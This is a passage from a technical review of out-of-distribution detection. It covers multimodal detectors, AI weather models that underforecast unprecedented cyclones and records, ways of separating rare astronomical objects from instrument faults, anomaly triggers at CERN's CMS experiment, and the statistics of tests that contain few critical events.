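A few experiments are closer to scientific measurement because their data types come from different sensors. Dong, Zhao and colleagues used a laser scanner and a camera to label street scenes, with vehicles as the OOD class. The FPR95 was 57.8% with the scanner alone, 53.4% after fusion with the camera and 49.0% when Agree-to-Disagree training was added. Without that training, adding the camera lowered the FPR95 by 4.4 points, compared with 11 to 21 points from adding flow to video on HMDB51. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, however. *MultiOOD* gives no result for the camera alone or for combining separate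 scores.

Doorenbos and colleagues tested their detector on objects recorded in colour and depth, treating half of the 50 categories as out-of-distribution. It reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.974 for the best existing detector. All the detectors in the test used both colour and depth, so the results don't show whether depth helped.

MMDG-Bench trains networks to diagnose mechanical faults from a motor's vibration and sound under one operating condition, then tests them under another. Removing the vibration signal lowered the accuracy of all nine training methods, by 10 to 40 percentage points. Removing the sound raised one method's accuracy from 56% to 68% and cut another's from 63% to 16%. These figures measure fault diagnosis, not OOD detection, but they show that the value of a second sensor can depend on how the network was trained. A poor result from one network that combines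 sensors therefore doesn't prove that the added sensor is uninformative.

The chest X-ray test by Duong and colleagues is more relevant than the video benchmarks because it included X-rays deliberately paired with the wrong reports. The classifier accepted most of these pairs even though it received both the image and the report. However, the researchers added noise only to the images, so the test cannot show whether a joint detector would hide a fault in the report.

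### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these tests both compares separate, fused and agreement-based detectors and distinguishes faults in one data type from faults in the relation between types. An astronomer could run such a test on a few thousand galaxies that have both an image and a spectrum, by introducing four kinds of fault into held-out pairs.

| Where the fault lies | Example | What it tests |
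|---|---|---|
| Image only | Stray light at several strengths | Whether a joint score weakens the signal from one data type |
| Spectrum only | Shifted wavelength calibration | Whether a large data type hides a fault in a smaller one |
| Both | Weak versions of both faults in the same pair | Whether combining weak evidence helps |
| Relation only | Spectra swapped between galaxies | Whether a detector notices mismatched pairs |

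Swapping spectra between galaxies changes neither the set of images nor the set of spectra. The image detector will flag the same images as before, and the spectrum detector the same spectra, so neither can detect the swaps. Any improvement over them has to come from scoring each image and spectrum together. The test should include random swaps and harder swaps between galaxies of similar type, brightness and distance, because a detector that catches only random swaps would miss many realistic catalogue errors.

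The test should compare the image score, the spectrum score, both scores with a Bonferroni correction, a score on fused features, an agreement score, and the image, spectrum and agreement scores together. All should use the same training galaxies and networks of similar size, with thresholds that give each a 5% false alarm rate on the same unaltered pairs. A control should combine two different scores on the image alone, since on HMDB51 that did about as well as adding a data type. With 2,000 pairs for each kind of fault, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points between detectors would be clear. Each network should be trained several times, because the video results varied by more than that between runs.

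If the fused score does better than the separate detectors on faults in a single data type, training the types together has produced better features. If it does worse on those faults and better only on swaps, the laboratory should keep its separate detectors and add an agreement score. Gao and colleagues' results with photographs and conversations suggest that the second outcome is possible, since their photograph score did better than the full joint score once the mismatched pairs were removed. The best choice for an archive would also depend on how often each fault occurs in it, which the astronomer would have to estimate from instrument logs and catalogue corrections.

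## Whether unusual inputs are the ones on which models fail

Detecting unusual inputs helps someone decide which predictions to trust only if the model does worse on those inputs than on others. Weather forecasting is a good field for checking whether it does, because forecasters learn within days how wrong a forecast was and can use decades of records to identify which storms and heatwaves had no precedent.

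### How a weather model learns

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since the mid-20th century that combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, so a five-day forecast requires 20 steps. Physics-based models compute each step from the equations of motion, which also apply to storms stronger than any on record.

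Typical training sets cover about four decades. For any given place, they contain plenty of hot days, few very hot ones and none above the record. The training objective can make forecasts of extremes worse. Many models minimise the mean squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If similar starting states lead to 100 mm of rain one time in ten and to no rain otherwise, the forecast that minimises this error is 10 mm, an amount that never falls. A model can therefore underestimate a severe storm even when its training data include many like it, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch that error.

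### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data for 1979–2015 to separate unfamiliarity from other causes of failure. This created artificial gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

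They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, which falls as the storm strengthens. In ERA5, pressures below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly correspond to Category 3–5 storms, and those below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest. The table shows the five training sets and how well the resulting models forecast Category 5 storms.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
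|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of samples, none with strong cyclones | About as good as with all the data |
| All samples with Category 3–5 cyclones, also about 25% | Far too weak |
| Samples with such cyclones in the western Pacific | Storms there too weak, but much better than with no strong cyclones at all |
| Samples with such cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same, for storms in the North Atlantic |

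Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the pressure forecasts from networks trained on the full data fell below 970 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

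Over all 20 storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones failed in two ways. When the forecast started a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, they had some skill for the first day, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, they predicted that the storm would weaken, with its pressure moving back towards those in their training data.

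The same networks matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so average accuracy did not reveal the failure. The random removal rules out the 25% reduction in data as the cause.

This is strong evidence that unfamiliar events can cause large errors, but it comes from one fairly early model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, though they did not test this.

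### Storms in another ocean

Keeping strong cyclones from other oceans in the training data made a large difference. Networks trained with these storms, but without strong western Pacific cyclones, predicted that all 13 western Pacific test storms would strengthen. They did about as well as the fully trained networks on three of the storms. They had fewer strong storms to learn from, which may explain why they did worse on the other ten.

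The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but their low pressure alone was not enough to help the networks. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs mainly from temperature differences. In the tropics, winds strengthen markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, whereas at higher latitudes low pressure often occurs with weak winds.

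A detector that pooled pressures from the whole globe would therefore not flag the pressures in a Category 5 cyclone as new. To detect the storm, it would have to score pressure together with wind and other variables, for the same reason that a joint detector can catch mismatched measurements. How well such a score would work on these storms is unknown.

### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai with more rain than the training data of three AI weather models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, contained for the area. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city peaked at 60 mm, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined the models' forecasts of the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks above 50 mm, and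 they had reasonable skill even eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

The researchers distinguish two ways a model could forecast such an event. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms in the same area and predicts a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics. They find no evidence of extrapolation and conclude that translocation probably explains the forecasts.

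The training data support this explanation. The combination of northward wind and humidity near Dubai was unprecedented, though neither was on its own, and it carried an exceptional amount of moisture into the region. But the data contained many storms of the same type with comparable or heavier rain between 20°N and 50°N. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai also responded to changes in the input almost anywhere on the globe, which suggests that the model could use patterns learned elsewhere.

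That sensitivity doesn't prove where the model learned to forecast the storm. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would test this directly, but it was too expensive, so Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered data. The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence for translocation because it removed the storms before training began.

The Dubai study also shows that models can fail on familiar events. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainstorms of the same type from 2020–2023, which peaked at about 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm, even though the training data included a storm with 126 mm. Smoothing probably explains part of this error, since neural networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones. FuXi's forecasts of the Dubai storm also suggest that rarity doesn't explain all of the error. The forecast peak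 was about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead, although the event was equally rare in the training data at both times.

### Records around the world

Single storms can give a misleading picture of a model. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts over a much larger set of records, in places where the temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 went beyond anything in the training period. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Each is a record at one point on the map, so a single heatwave can account for many of them.

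Across all weather conditions, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were mostly more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models generally predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

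Part of that pattern would appear even if a model forecast the average outcome perfectly, because the comparison picks events by their outcome. Suppose daily temperature is the sum of a predictable part with a standard deviation of 4 degrees and an independent, unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 3, both Gaussian. On days that turn out 15 degrees above normal, the predictable part averages 9.6 degrees above normal, so the forecast is 5.4 degrees too low on average. At 20 degrees above normal, the gap is 7.2 degrees. So a shortfall that grows with the size of the record does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

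The comparison with HRES is more informative, since both kinds of model are tested on the same selected events. But Messori and colleagues warn that selecting events by outcome can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. A local record may also closely resemble events elsewhere in the training data, as Dubai's did. The results show that AI models do relatively worse on records, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity.

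Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models mostly outperform physics-based ones on temperature extremes covered by the training data. The evidence favours physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, with exceptions. In December 2022, a cold front lowered temperatures on the US High Plains by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models did, but not how sharp the drop would be.

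A storm can be unusual in its path as well as its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather generally predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models, but did worse on rare paths with a sudden turn. A detector that checked only for extreme wind or pressure could miss such a storm.

### Newer models and 178 cyclones

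The comparison of records covered models that give a single forecast. Newer probabilistic models produce many possible forecasts and don't have to average them into one. Physics World reports that the team behind the record comparison is now testing such models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) already compares three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones.

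All the storms eventually reached hurricane strength. The researchers kept only storms that appeared in enough of the forecasts, and scored each model on how much probability it placed near a storm's observed positions. The table shows the share of these storms on which each AI model beat the physics-based ensemble.

| Year | Storms scored | AI model | Better than the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
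| 2021–2023 | 106 | GenCast | 68% |
| 2021–2023 | 106 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 2025 | 41 | FGN | about 90% |
| 2025 | 41 | GenCast, operational version | 78% |

In 2025, FGN and GenCast also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately than the physics-based ensemble. Their gains over the ensemble were larger around cyclones than globally, so the AI models did not always lose their advantage in difficult weather. But both underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while the ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

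Wind and pressure were still related almost as strongly in the AI forecasts as in the reference data, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88. A detector that only checked whether the predicted wind and pressure were consistent with each other might therefore accept forecasts with winds that were too weak.

These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. The newer models were trained on many strong cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues did not test them on storms stronger than those in the training data. Their results show that models can forecast a dangerous event well if they were trained on similar events, and that a model's accuracy can differ between a storm's location and its strength.

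### What a detector could have noticed

The cases do not line up neatly into familiar inputs with small errors and unfamiliar inputs with large ones.

| Case | Familiar from training? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Category 5 cyclone, no strong cyclones in training, forecast started when strong | No | Far too weak |
| The same cyclone, forecast started when weak | The start was, the outcome was not | Far too weak |
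| Dubai storm, GraphCast | Not locally, but similar storms occurred elsewhere | Good |
| Heaviest rainstorms of 2020–2023, GraphCast | Yes, although rare | Far too weak |

Whether a detector would flag the Dubai storm depends on the data it was fitted to. A detector fitted only to the weather around Dubai would probably flag the combination of wind and humidity as the storm arrived, while one fitted to the whole 20–50°N band might accept it. Accepting it would be right for a user deciding whether to trust GraphCast, but an emergency planner might still want a warning that the city faced unprecedented rain.

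Forecasts that start from a weak cyclone are harder to handle, because the input may give little sign of what is coming. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting state of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona instead followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Although this storm exists only in a model, it shows that nearly identical inputs can lead to very different outcomes. A detector whose score changes smoothly with the input would score both starting states almost the same.

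Scoring the forecast instead of the starting state might not help either. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures close to those in their training data, so their forecasts of a Category 5 storm could look ordinary. All five networks also wrongly predicted that Lee would initially weaken, so a detector based on their disagreement could have missed the error. A check on the balance of forces in the storm would not have separated good forecasts from bad ones, because winds near the centre broke that balance even in forecasts from networks trained on all the data.

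Scoring new observations as they arrive is more promising. For the forecasts that began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, a detector could flag the real storm once it moved beyond the training range. The warning would come too late for the first forecast, but perhaps in time to switch to a physics-based model for the next one.

None of these studies ran an OOD detector on its events, and the review by Messori and colleagues describes no such test. Sun and colleagues call for early warning signals that an AI weather model is failing, but do not test any. The humidity experiment by Raonić and colleagues used a detector on weather forecasts, but its shifted inputs came from other continents, not from record events.

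### Running detectors on the cyclone experiment

The 25 FourCastNet networks, whose weights are public, would make a good test. Researchers could fit the same kinds of detector separately to each of the five training sets, then score the starting states alone, the networks' features, and the starting states paired with their forecasts. They should set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary days not used in training.

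The key comparison would run the same Category 5 cyclone through networks trained on all the data, which includes such storms, and networks trained without strong cyclones. If a detector gives the cyclone a high score for both groups, it is responding to the storm's strength, not to whether the network can forecast it. A useful detector would flag the storm much more often for the networks that fail to forecast it.

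The networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones would test whether a detector can recognise familiar dynamics in a new place. If these networks forecast a strong storm there well, a useful detector should give that storm a lower score for them than for the networks trained without any strong cyclones. The forecasts started from weak storms would show how early a warning could come.

The detectors should also have to beat simple predictors of error, such as the length of the forecast and the spread between forecasts. If their scores add no information beyond these predictors, the detectors may still find unusual weather, but they would not help a forecaster judge when to distrust the model. Extending the test to heatwaves or heavy rain would require new networks trained without those events. For FourCastNet, training each network takes about seven days on four graphics processors.

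## Telling a rare real event from a faulty measurement

Automatically deleting flagged inputs keeps corrupted data out of the results, but it can also discard evidence of an important discovery or emergency. Forecasters learn within days whether a flagged storm was real, but astronomers can rarely check a flagged galaxy that quickly because telescope time is scarce. If software deletes the galaxy's data, nobody may look at it again.

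### Three causes of a flag

A flagged input can come from a fault, a rare event of a known kind or something new. Each calls for a different response.

| Cause | In a galaxy survey | In a hospital | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A cosmic ray hits the camera | The patient moves during a scan | Discard or repeat the measurement and check the instrument |
| Rare but known | A gravitational lens | A rare cancer | Keep the data and ask a specialist, since the model has seen few such cases |
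| New | An object that fits no known class | An unseen disease | Save the raw data and measure again soon, if possible with another instrument |

A high out-of-distribution score alone doesn't show whether an input is a rare real event or a faulty measurement. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) lists 1,681 unusual images from Euclid, a European space telescope. They include nearly blank frames, sources cut off at the edge, bright stars, noisy images of faint objects, and galaxies that may have double nuclei or lopsided shapes. The list is meant for quality control, and the paper gives no calibrated detection rate.

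An object's position in the embedding can be more informative than its anomaly score. *Evaluating Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection for Identifying Unusual Galaxy Morphologies* (2026) mapped 38,853 galaxies observed by the James Webb Space Telescope. Stars, noisy detections and bright sources at the image edge formed groups separate from a high-scoring group of mostly disturbed or multi-part galaxies. An astronomer could label a few members of each group instead of every flagged object. This works for recurring faults, but a one-off fault would not form a group, and neither would the first example of a new kind of object.

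Even when every flagged object is real and not a measurement fault, a common kind of anomaly can crowd out a rarer one. According to *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* (2026), an earlier survey search found eight gravitational lens candidates and numerous galaxy mergers, which tend to dominate anomaly rankings because they are far more common than lenses. If 1,000 mergers and 10 lenses had similar scores, the top 100 objects would include about one lens.

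### Adding infrared to Euclid's optical images

Other data types might help separate faults from real objects. Siudek, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, trained the model AstroPT on about 300,000 galaxies from Euclid's first major data release. AstroPT learns to predict each image patch from the patches before it. One version used optical images, another added infrared images, and a third also added each galaxy's spectral energy distribution (SED), its brightness in several wavelength bands.

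Siudek and colleagues removed sources that the survey's quality checks had flagged, then ran two detectors, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor (LOF), on the embeddings. LOF compares the density of points around an object with the density around its neighbours. The table shows what each detector mainly found.

| Data used | Isolation forest | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Optical images | Large galaxies with complex structure, some with rings | Cosmic rays, nearby bright stars, ghost reflections |
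| Optical and infrared images | Images with several sources, possibly interacting galaxies | Images with several sources, possibly interacting galaxies |
| Both kinds of image and SEDs | Very dusty galaxies | Mostly artefacts, plus the isolation forest's two most prominent finds |

On optical images alone, the choice of detector determined whether the list contained mostly artefacts or mostly interesting galaxies, so using one data type does not necessarily produce a list full of artefacts. The artefacts in LOF's list were also useful to find, because the standard quality checks had missed them.

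Adding infrared data led the detectors to flag possible interacting galaxies, but some were probably unrelated galaxies at different distances along the same line of sight. The detectors did not use distance, and the fixed-size images were often large enough to include neighbours. Siudek and colleagues judge that the anomalies became potentially more interesting as they added data, but they support this with examples rather than counts.

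More data can also introduce differences between instruments. Adding SEDs split the embedding into two main branches because different ground-based telescopes had observed the northern and southern fields. A detector could then flag a galaxy partly because of the telescope that observed it. Muthukrishna (2026) proposes a model with separate embeddings for the physics and the instrument, and lists anomaly detection among its uses. If the separation works, a fault should look unusual mainly in the instrument embedding.

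### Euclid images paired with DESI spectra

A 2026 benchmark, *Benchmarking foundation models for unsupervised discovery in large multimodal astrophysical datasets*, tests the models AstroPT, AstroCLIP and AION on galaxies with both a Euclid image and a spectrum from DESI, a ground-based survey. AstroCLIP aligns images and spectra by contrastive training. AION learns by predicting hidden parts of the data from the rest, across 39 data types (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025, *AION-1*).

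The benchmark estimates how densely the embeddings fill the space around each object and treats objects in sparse regions as rare. It combines this rarity in each data type with a measure of how poorly the object's image and spectrum match. The most unusual objects in a single data type were often instrumental artefacts. Combining the types turned up more gravitational lens candidates and active galactic nuclei, which are galaxy centres where a black hole is pulling in matter. Both findings come from qualitative inspection, which didn't measure the share of artefacts among the objects found either way.

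Combining data types could help separate rare real objects from artefacts, because independent artefacts seldom affect both measurements of the same object. Suppose that artefacts independently make 1% of images and 1% of spectra look rare, while a real class that makes up 0.1% of objects looks rare in both. Artefacts then outnumber the real class by about 20 to 1 among objects that look rare in at least one data type. But only 0.01% of all objects look rare in both because of artefacts, so the real class outnumbers them there by 10 to 1.

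Requiring an object to look rare in both its image and its spectrum doesn't help rule out a fault that affects both, such as contamination by light from a bright star. It would also miss a galaxy with a new shape but an ordinary spectrum.

A mismatch between an image and its spectrum is hard to interpret because either a cosmic ray or a real gravitational lens can cause it. A lens does so when the spectrum contains light from two galaxies at different distances. A misalignment score can therefore find lenses, but it cannot by itself distinguish them from faults. Astronomers would learn more from seeing the image, spectrum and misalignment scores separately than from only their combination.

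The three models often flagged the same extreme outliers but ranked them differently, which matters when telescope time is limited. If two models had the same top 10 objects but shared only half of the next 90, their top-100 lists would have 55 objects in common. Overlap between the lists is also weak evidence that an object is real, since a blank image could be an extreme outlier for all three models.

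The benchmark paper attributes the different rankings to the models' training objectives and built-in assumptions. Which instruments supplied the training data may also contribute. AION's original training data included DESI spectra but no Euclid images, so even an ordinary Euclid image comes from a telescope that is new to the model.

### X-ray spectra and published papers

Published papers about an astronomical object can serve as another data type. *Augmenting Representations with Scientific Papers* (Pinciroli Vago, Di Tella and colleagues, 2026) paired 11,447 X-ray spectra from the Chandra space telescope with language-model summaries of papers about the same sources, and used contrastive training to align the two. An isolation forest then scored how anomalous each of 1,719 test objects was in the shared embedding.

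The top 1%, about 17 objects, included a gravitational lens system and an ultraluminous X-ray source. A separate paper identified the X-ray source as a candidate for a rare pulsating type. That paper appeared after Pinciroli Vago and colleagues had collected their data, so their model could not have learned from it. This is encouraging, but they describe only these two objects from the top 1%, and the rest could include many artefacts. They suggest adding physical knowledge to the detector so that it ranks theoretically interesting objects above statistical artefacts.

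The method is better suited to finding rare examples of known classes than to finding new kinds of object, because a source nobody has written about has no text to compare with its spectrum. Its anomaly scores also depended on class, and quasars (extremely bright active galactic nuclei) had a higher median score than typical active galactic nuclei.

### Why rare classes score like unknown ones

A training set is long-tailed if a few "head" classes supply most of the examples and many "tail" classes have only a few each. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures the imbalance by ρ, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, and assumes that class sizes fall exponentially. With ten classes and ρ = 100, for example, the three largest classes might have 5,000, 2,997 and 1,797 examples, and the three smallest 139, 83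 and 50.

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes two typical errors that detectors make on long-tailed data, which are mistaking tail-class inputs for OOD inputs and assigning OOD inputs to head classes. Class frequencies alone can cause both errors.

For example, suppose a classifier that separates lenses from ordinary galaxies is trained on 100 ordinary galaxies for every lens. An image has features that are 100 times as likely for a lens as for an ordinary galaxy. The two ratios cancel, so an ideal classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. If the training data had contained equal numbers of each class, the probability of a lens would have been 99%. A detector based on the maximum softmax probability would therefore flag a fairly clear lens as unfamiliar. Now suppose an artefact fits both classes equally badly. The classifier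 gives "ordinary galaxy" a probability of 99% from the class frequencies alone, so the detector accepts the artefact.

Fifty examples of a class may not show how much it varies, so a new member can lie far from all of them in feature space. A density model also gives rare classes higher abnormality scores, as in Li and colleagues' example of dog breeds.

An overall false alarm rate can hide high false alarm rates in rare classes. In the ten-class example, the four smallest classes make up 504 of 12,408 examples, or 4.1%, so a detector could reject all of them and still meet a 5% false alarm rate. Users should therefore measure the false alarm rate for each class.

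One remedy is to train on outlier examples as well, with an extra loss term that pushes the class probabilities for an outlier towards equal values. If the outliers resemble a tail class (one with few training examples), the network can learn to make less confident predictions for that class too. Other methods separate the features of known classes from those of OOD inputs, either through contrastive training or by learning a typical feature vector for each tail class.

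*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) uses a neural network to classify spectra of short-lived events such as supernovae. Fine-tuning the network on examples of anomalies raised the share of rare spectra it caught from 34.3% to 82.4%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The gains were largest for rare events whose spectra resemble those of common classes, such as novae.

ASTRANet is meant to flag rare spectra, whereas long-tailed OOD detection counts flagging an input from a rare (tail) class as an error. Users have to decide whether they want rare classes flagged before comparing the results. Neither approach separates faulty measurements from new phenomena, since both kinds of input can lie outside the known classes.

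### Keeping the flagged events at CERN

The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, cannot store every collision, so it uses anomaly detectors to decide what to keep. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), the experiment's first filter, the Level-1 trigger, reduces 40 million events per second to 100,000 and has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event. Most conventional triggers look for signatures physicists already expect, so they can discard an unexpected kind of event.

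AXOL1TL, one of two anomaly detectors in the trigger, looks for unusual combinations of particles and energy. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) describes its input as up to 19 roughly measured objects, such as muons and jets (sprays of particles). AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, whose training pulls the compressed numbers towards a standard Gaussian. It is trained on randomly selected collisions, so an unusual event may produce numbers far from zero.

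The second detector, CICADA, works directly on a coarse image of the energy deposited in the calorimeter. During training, a large autoencoder scores these images, and a much smaller network learns to predict the scores quickly enough for the trigger.

Early tests ran outside the live trigger. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes an autoencoder running in a copy of the trigger hardware with a 50-nanosecond time limit. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports the first real-time use of such anomaly detectors to select data at the LHC. In 2024, the detectors AXOL1TL and CICADA selected more than four billion events for permanent storage. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) adds that events selected only by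 these two detectors made up less than 1% of the Level-1 trigger's total rate.

The 2024 version of AXOL1TL scored events by the compressed numbers alone. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that a fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error instead and adds another network to extract features. For most simulated new-physics signals, it caught a larger share than the fourth version at the same total rate. A sixth version is in development. ATLAS, another LHC experiment, has begun more cautiously with its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. It keeps 1 event per second at the hardware stage and 0.1 at the software stage. The targets are 500 and 10 per second, respectively.

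The rate budget determines the threshold. To keep 400 events per second out of 40 million, for instance, a trigger would accept only the most unusual 1 in 100,000. A false alarm uses some storage, while an unusual event that scores too low is lost unless another trigger keeps it. Faults still matter because they use up the budget. If a noisy sensor caused 1 in 10,000 events to score high, it would add 4,000 events per second. Physicists would have to fix or mask the sensor, or raise the threshold and lose real events.

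The stored events still need sorting. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the events AXOL1TL selected, which shows that the trigger keeps real and fairly rare processes. The next step, according to Vami, is to search this dataset for signatures that conventional triggers cannot select.

An earlier CMS search, using data from 2016–2018, shows how such sorting can work. Collisions that produce a high total mass are rare, so a plain reconstruction error would flag them just because they are rare. One of the search's five methods therefore made its threshold depend on the mass, so that each event was compared with others of similar mass. The physicists then looked among the most unusual events for a peak at one mass, which a new particle would produce. None of the methods found an excess above three standard deviations.

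CMS physicists also tested this kind of search on a sample containing top quarks, without labeling those events for the classifier. The classifier found them, and the measurements that most influenced its score revealed the top quark's known properties, including its mass. Astronomers can rarely check a flagged object this way, because they may have only one example of an unusual object.

### Sorting a sample of flags by hand

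To test whether detectors can distinguish faults, rare known objects and new ones, astronomers need flagged observations that experts have sorted into those three groups. No published search appears to report how many of its flagged observations fell into each group. Rizhko and Bloom inspected outliers among variable stars but did not give these counts.

The matched Euclid and DESI data would suit such a test. Researchers could take the same number of flagged objects from an image detector, a spectrum detector, a misalignment score and a combined score. Two experts would sort each object independently, without knowing which detector had flagged it. They would need the image, the spectrum, the instrument logs and the catalogues of known objects, and their labels would need to include "ordinary" and "cannot tell". They should also sort some randomly chosen unflagged objects to find out what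 the detectors miss.

At two minutes per object, one expert could sort 1,681 flags, the number in the 2026 Euclid list, in about 56 hours. Some labels would need further observations, since a cosmic ray should disappear from a second image while a real galaxy should remain. The label "new" would stay provisional until astronomers had ruled out known explanations. Few objects would probably be new, so the test would provide more evidence about faults and rare known classes than about new objects.

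The counts would show how many real objects an automatic filter would delete. If a list of 1,000 flags contained 700 faults, 290 rare known objects and 10 new ones, deleting the whole list would remove 300 real objects along with the faults. If the combined score's list contained only 200 faults, that would support the impression from the benchmark that combining data types brings up more real objects. It would then make sense to search that list for discoveries rather than delete it automatically.

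## What a test with few critical events can show

Record storms, unseen diseases and new kinds of galaxy rarely appear in test data, so researchers test detectors mainly on OOD inputs that are easy to collect, such as photographs of other objects or maps of other continents. A detector can do well on those inputs and still miss most critical events, or raise so many false alarms that the few events it catches are hard to pick out.

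### Why most flags are false

Suppose an archive of a million inputs contains 100 critical events. A detector with a 5% miss rate catches 95 of them. The table shows how many ordinary inputs it flags at three false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | Events caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually misses more events. If π is the share of inputs that are events (the base rate), d the share of events caught and f the false alarm rate, then

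precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The detector in the first row would have a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of events and ordinary inputs, but in the archive only about one in 530 of its flags is correct. An expert spending two minutes on each flag would need about 1,670 hours to check them all, compared with 37 hours at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that too many false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

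Nobody knows the base rate of an event that has never occurred, but a laboratory can compute the precision for several plausible rates. If the base rate is 10 events per million instead of 100, the precision in the second row falls from 8.7% to 0.9%.

### How pooling hides a failure

Suppose a test set contains 990 easy OOD inputs, on which a detector has an AUROC of 0.99, and 10 critical events, on which it does no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is the average over all OOD inputs:

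0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.985

If the detector ranked all ten critical events above every ordinary input, the pooled figure would be 0.990. A perfect detector of critical events would therefore score half a percentage point higher than a useless one, which is less than the variation between training runs in many benchmarks.

Giving each type of event equal weight reveals the failure, since the average of 0.99 and 0.50 is 0.745. But this average depends heavily on only ten events, so it is better to report each type separately, with its uncertainty.

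### What ten events can prove

If a detector misses each event independently with probability m, the chance that it catches all n events in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. For ten events, this chance is 5% when m is 26%. A detector that catches all ten events could therefore still have a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The table gives this upper limit for other results.

| Events caught | Highest miss rate still possible |
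|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 51% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |
| 472 of 473 | 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of critical events, a test needs 299 events with no misses, or 473 with one miss. The cyclone experiment had only 20 Category 5 test storms, so even a detector that caught them all could have a true miss rate as high as about one in seven for such storms.

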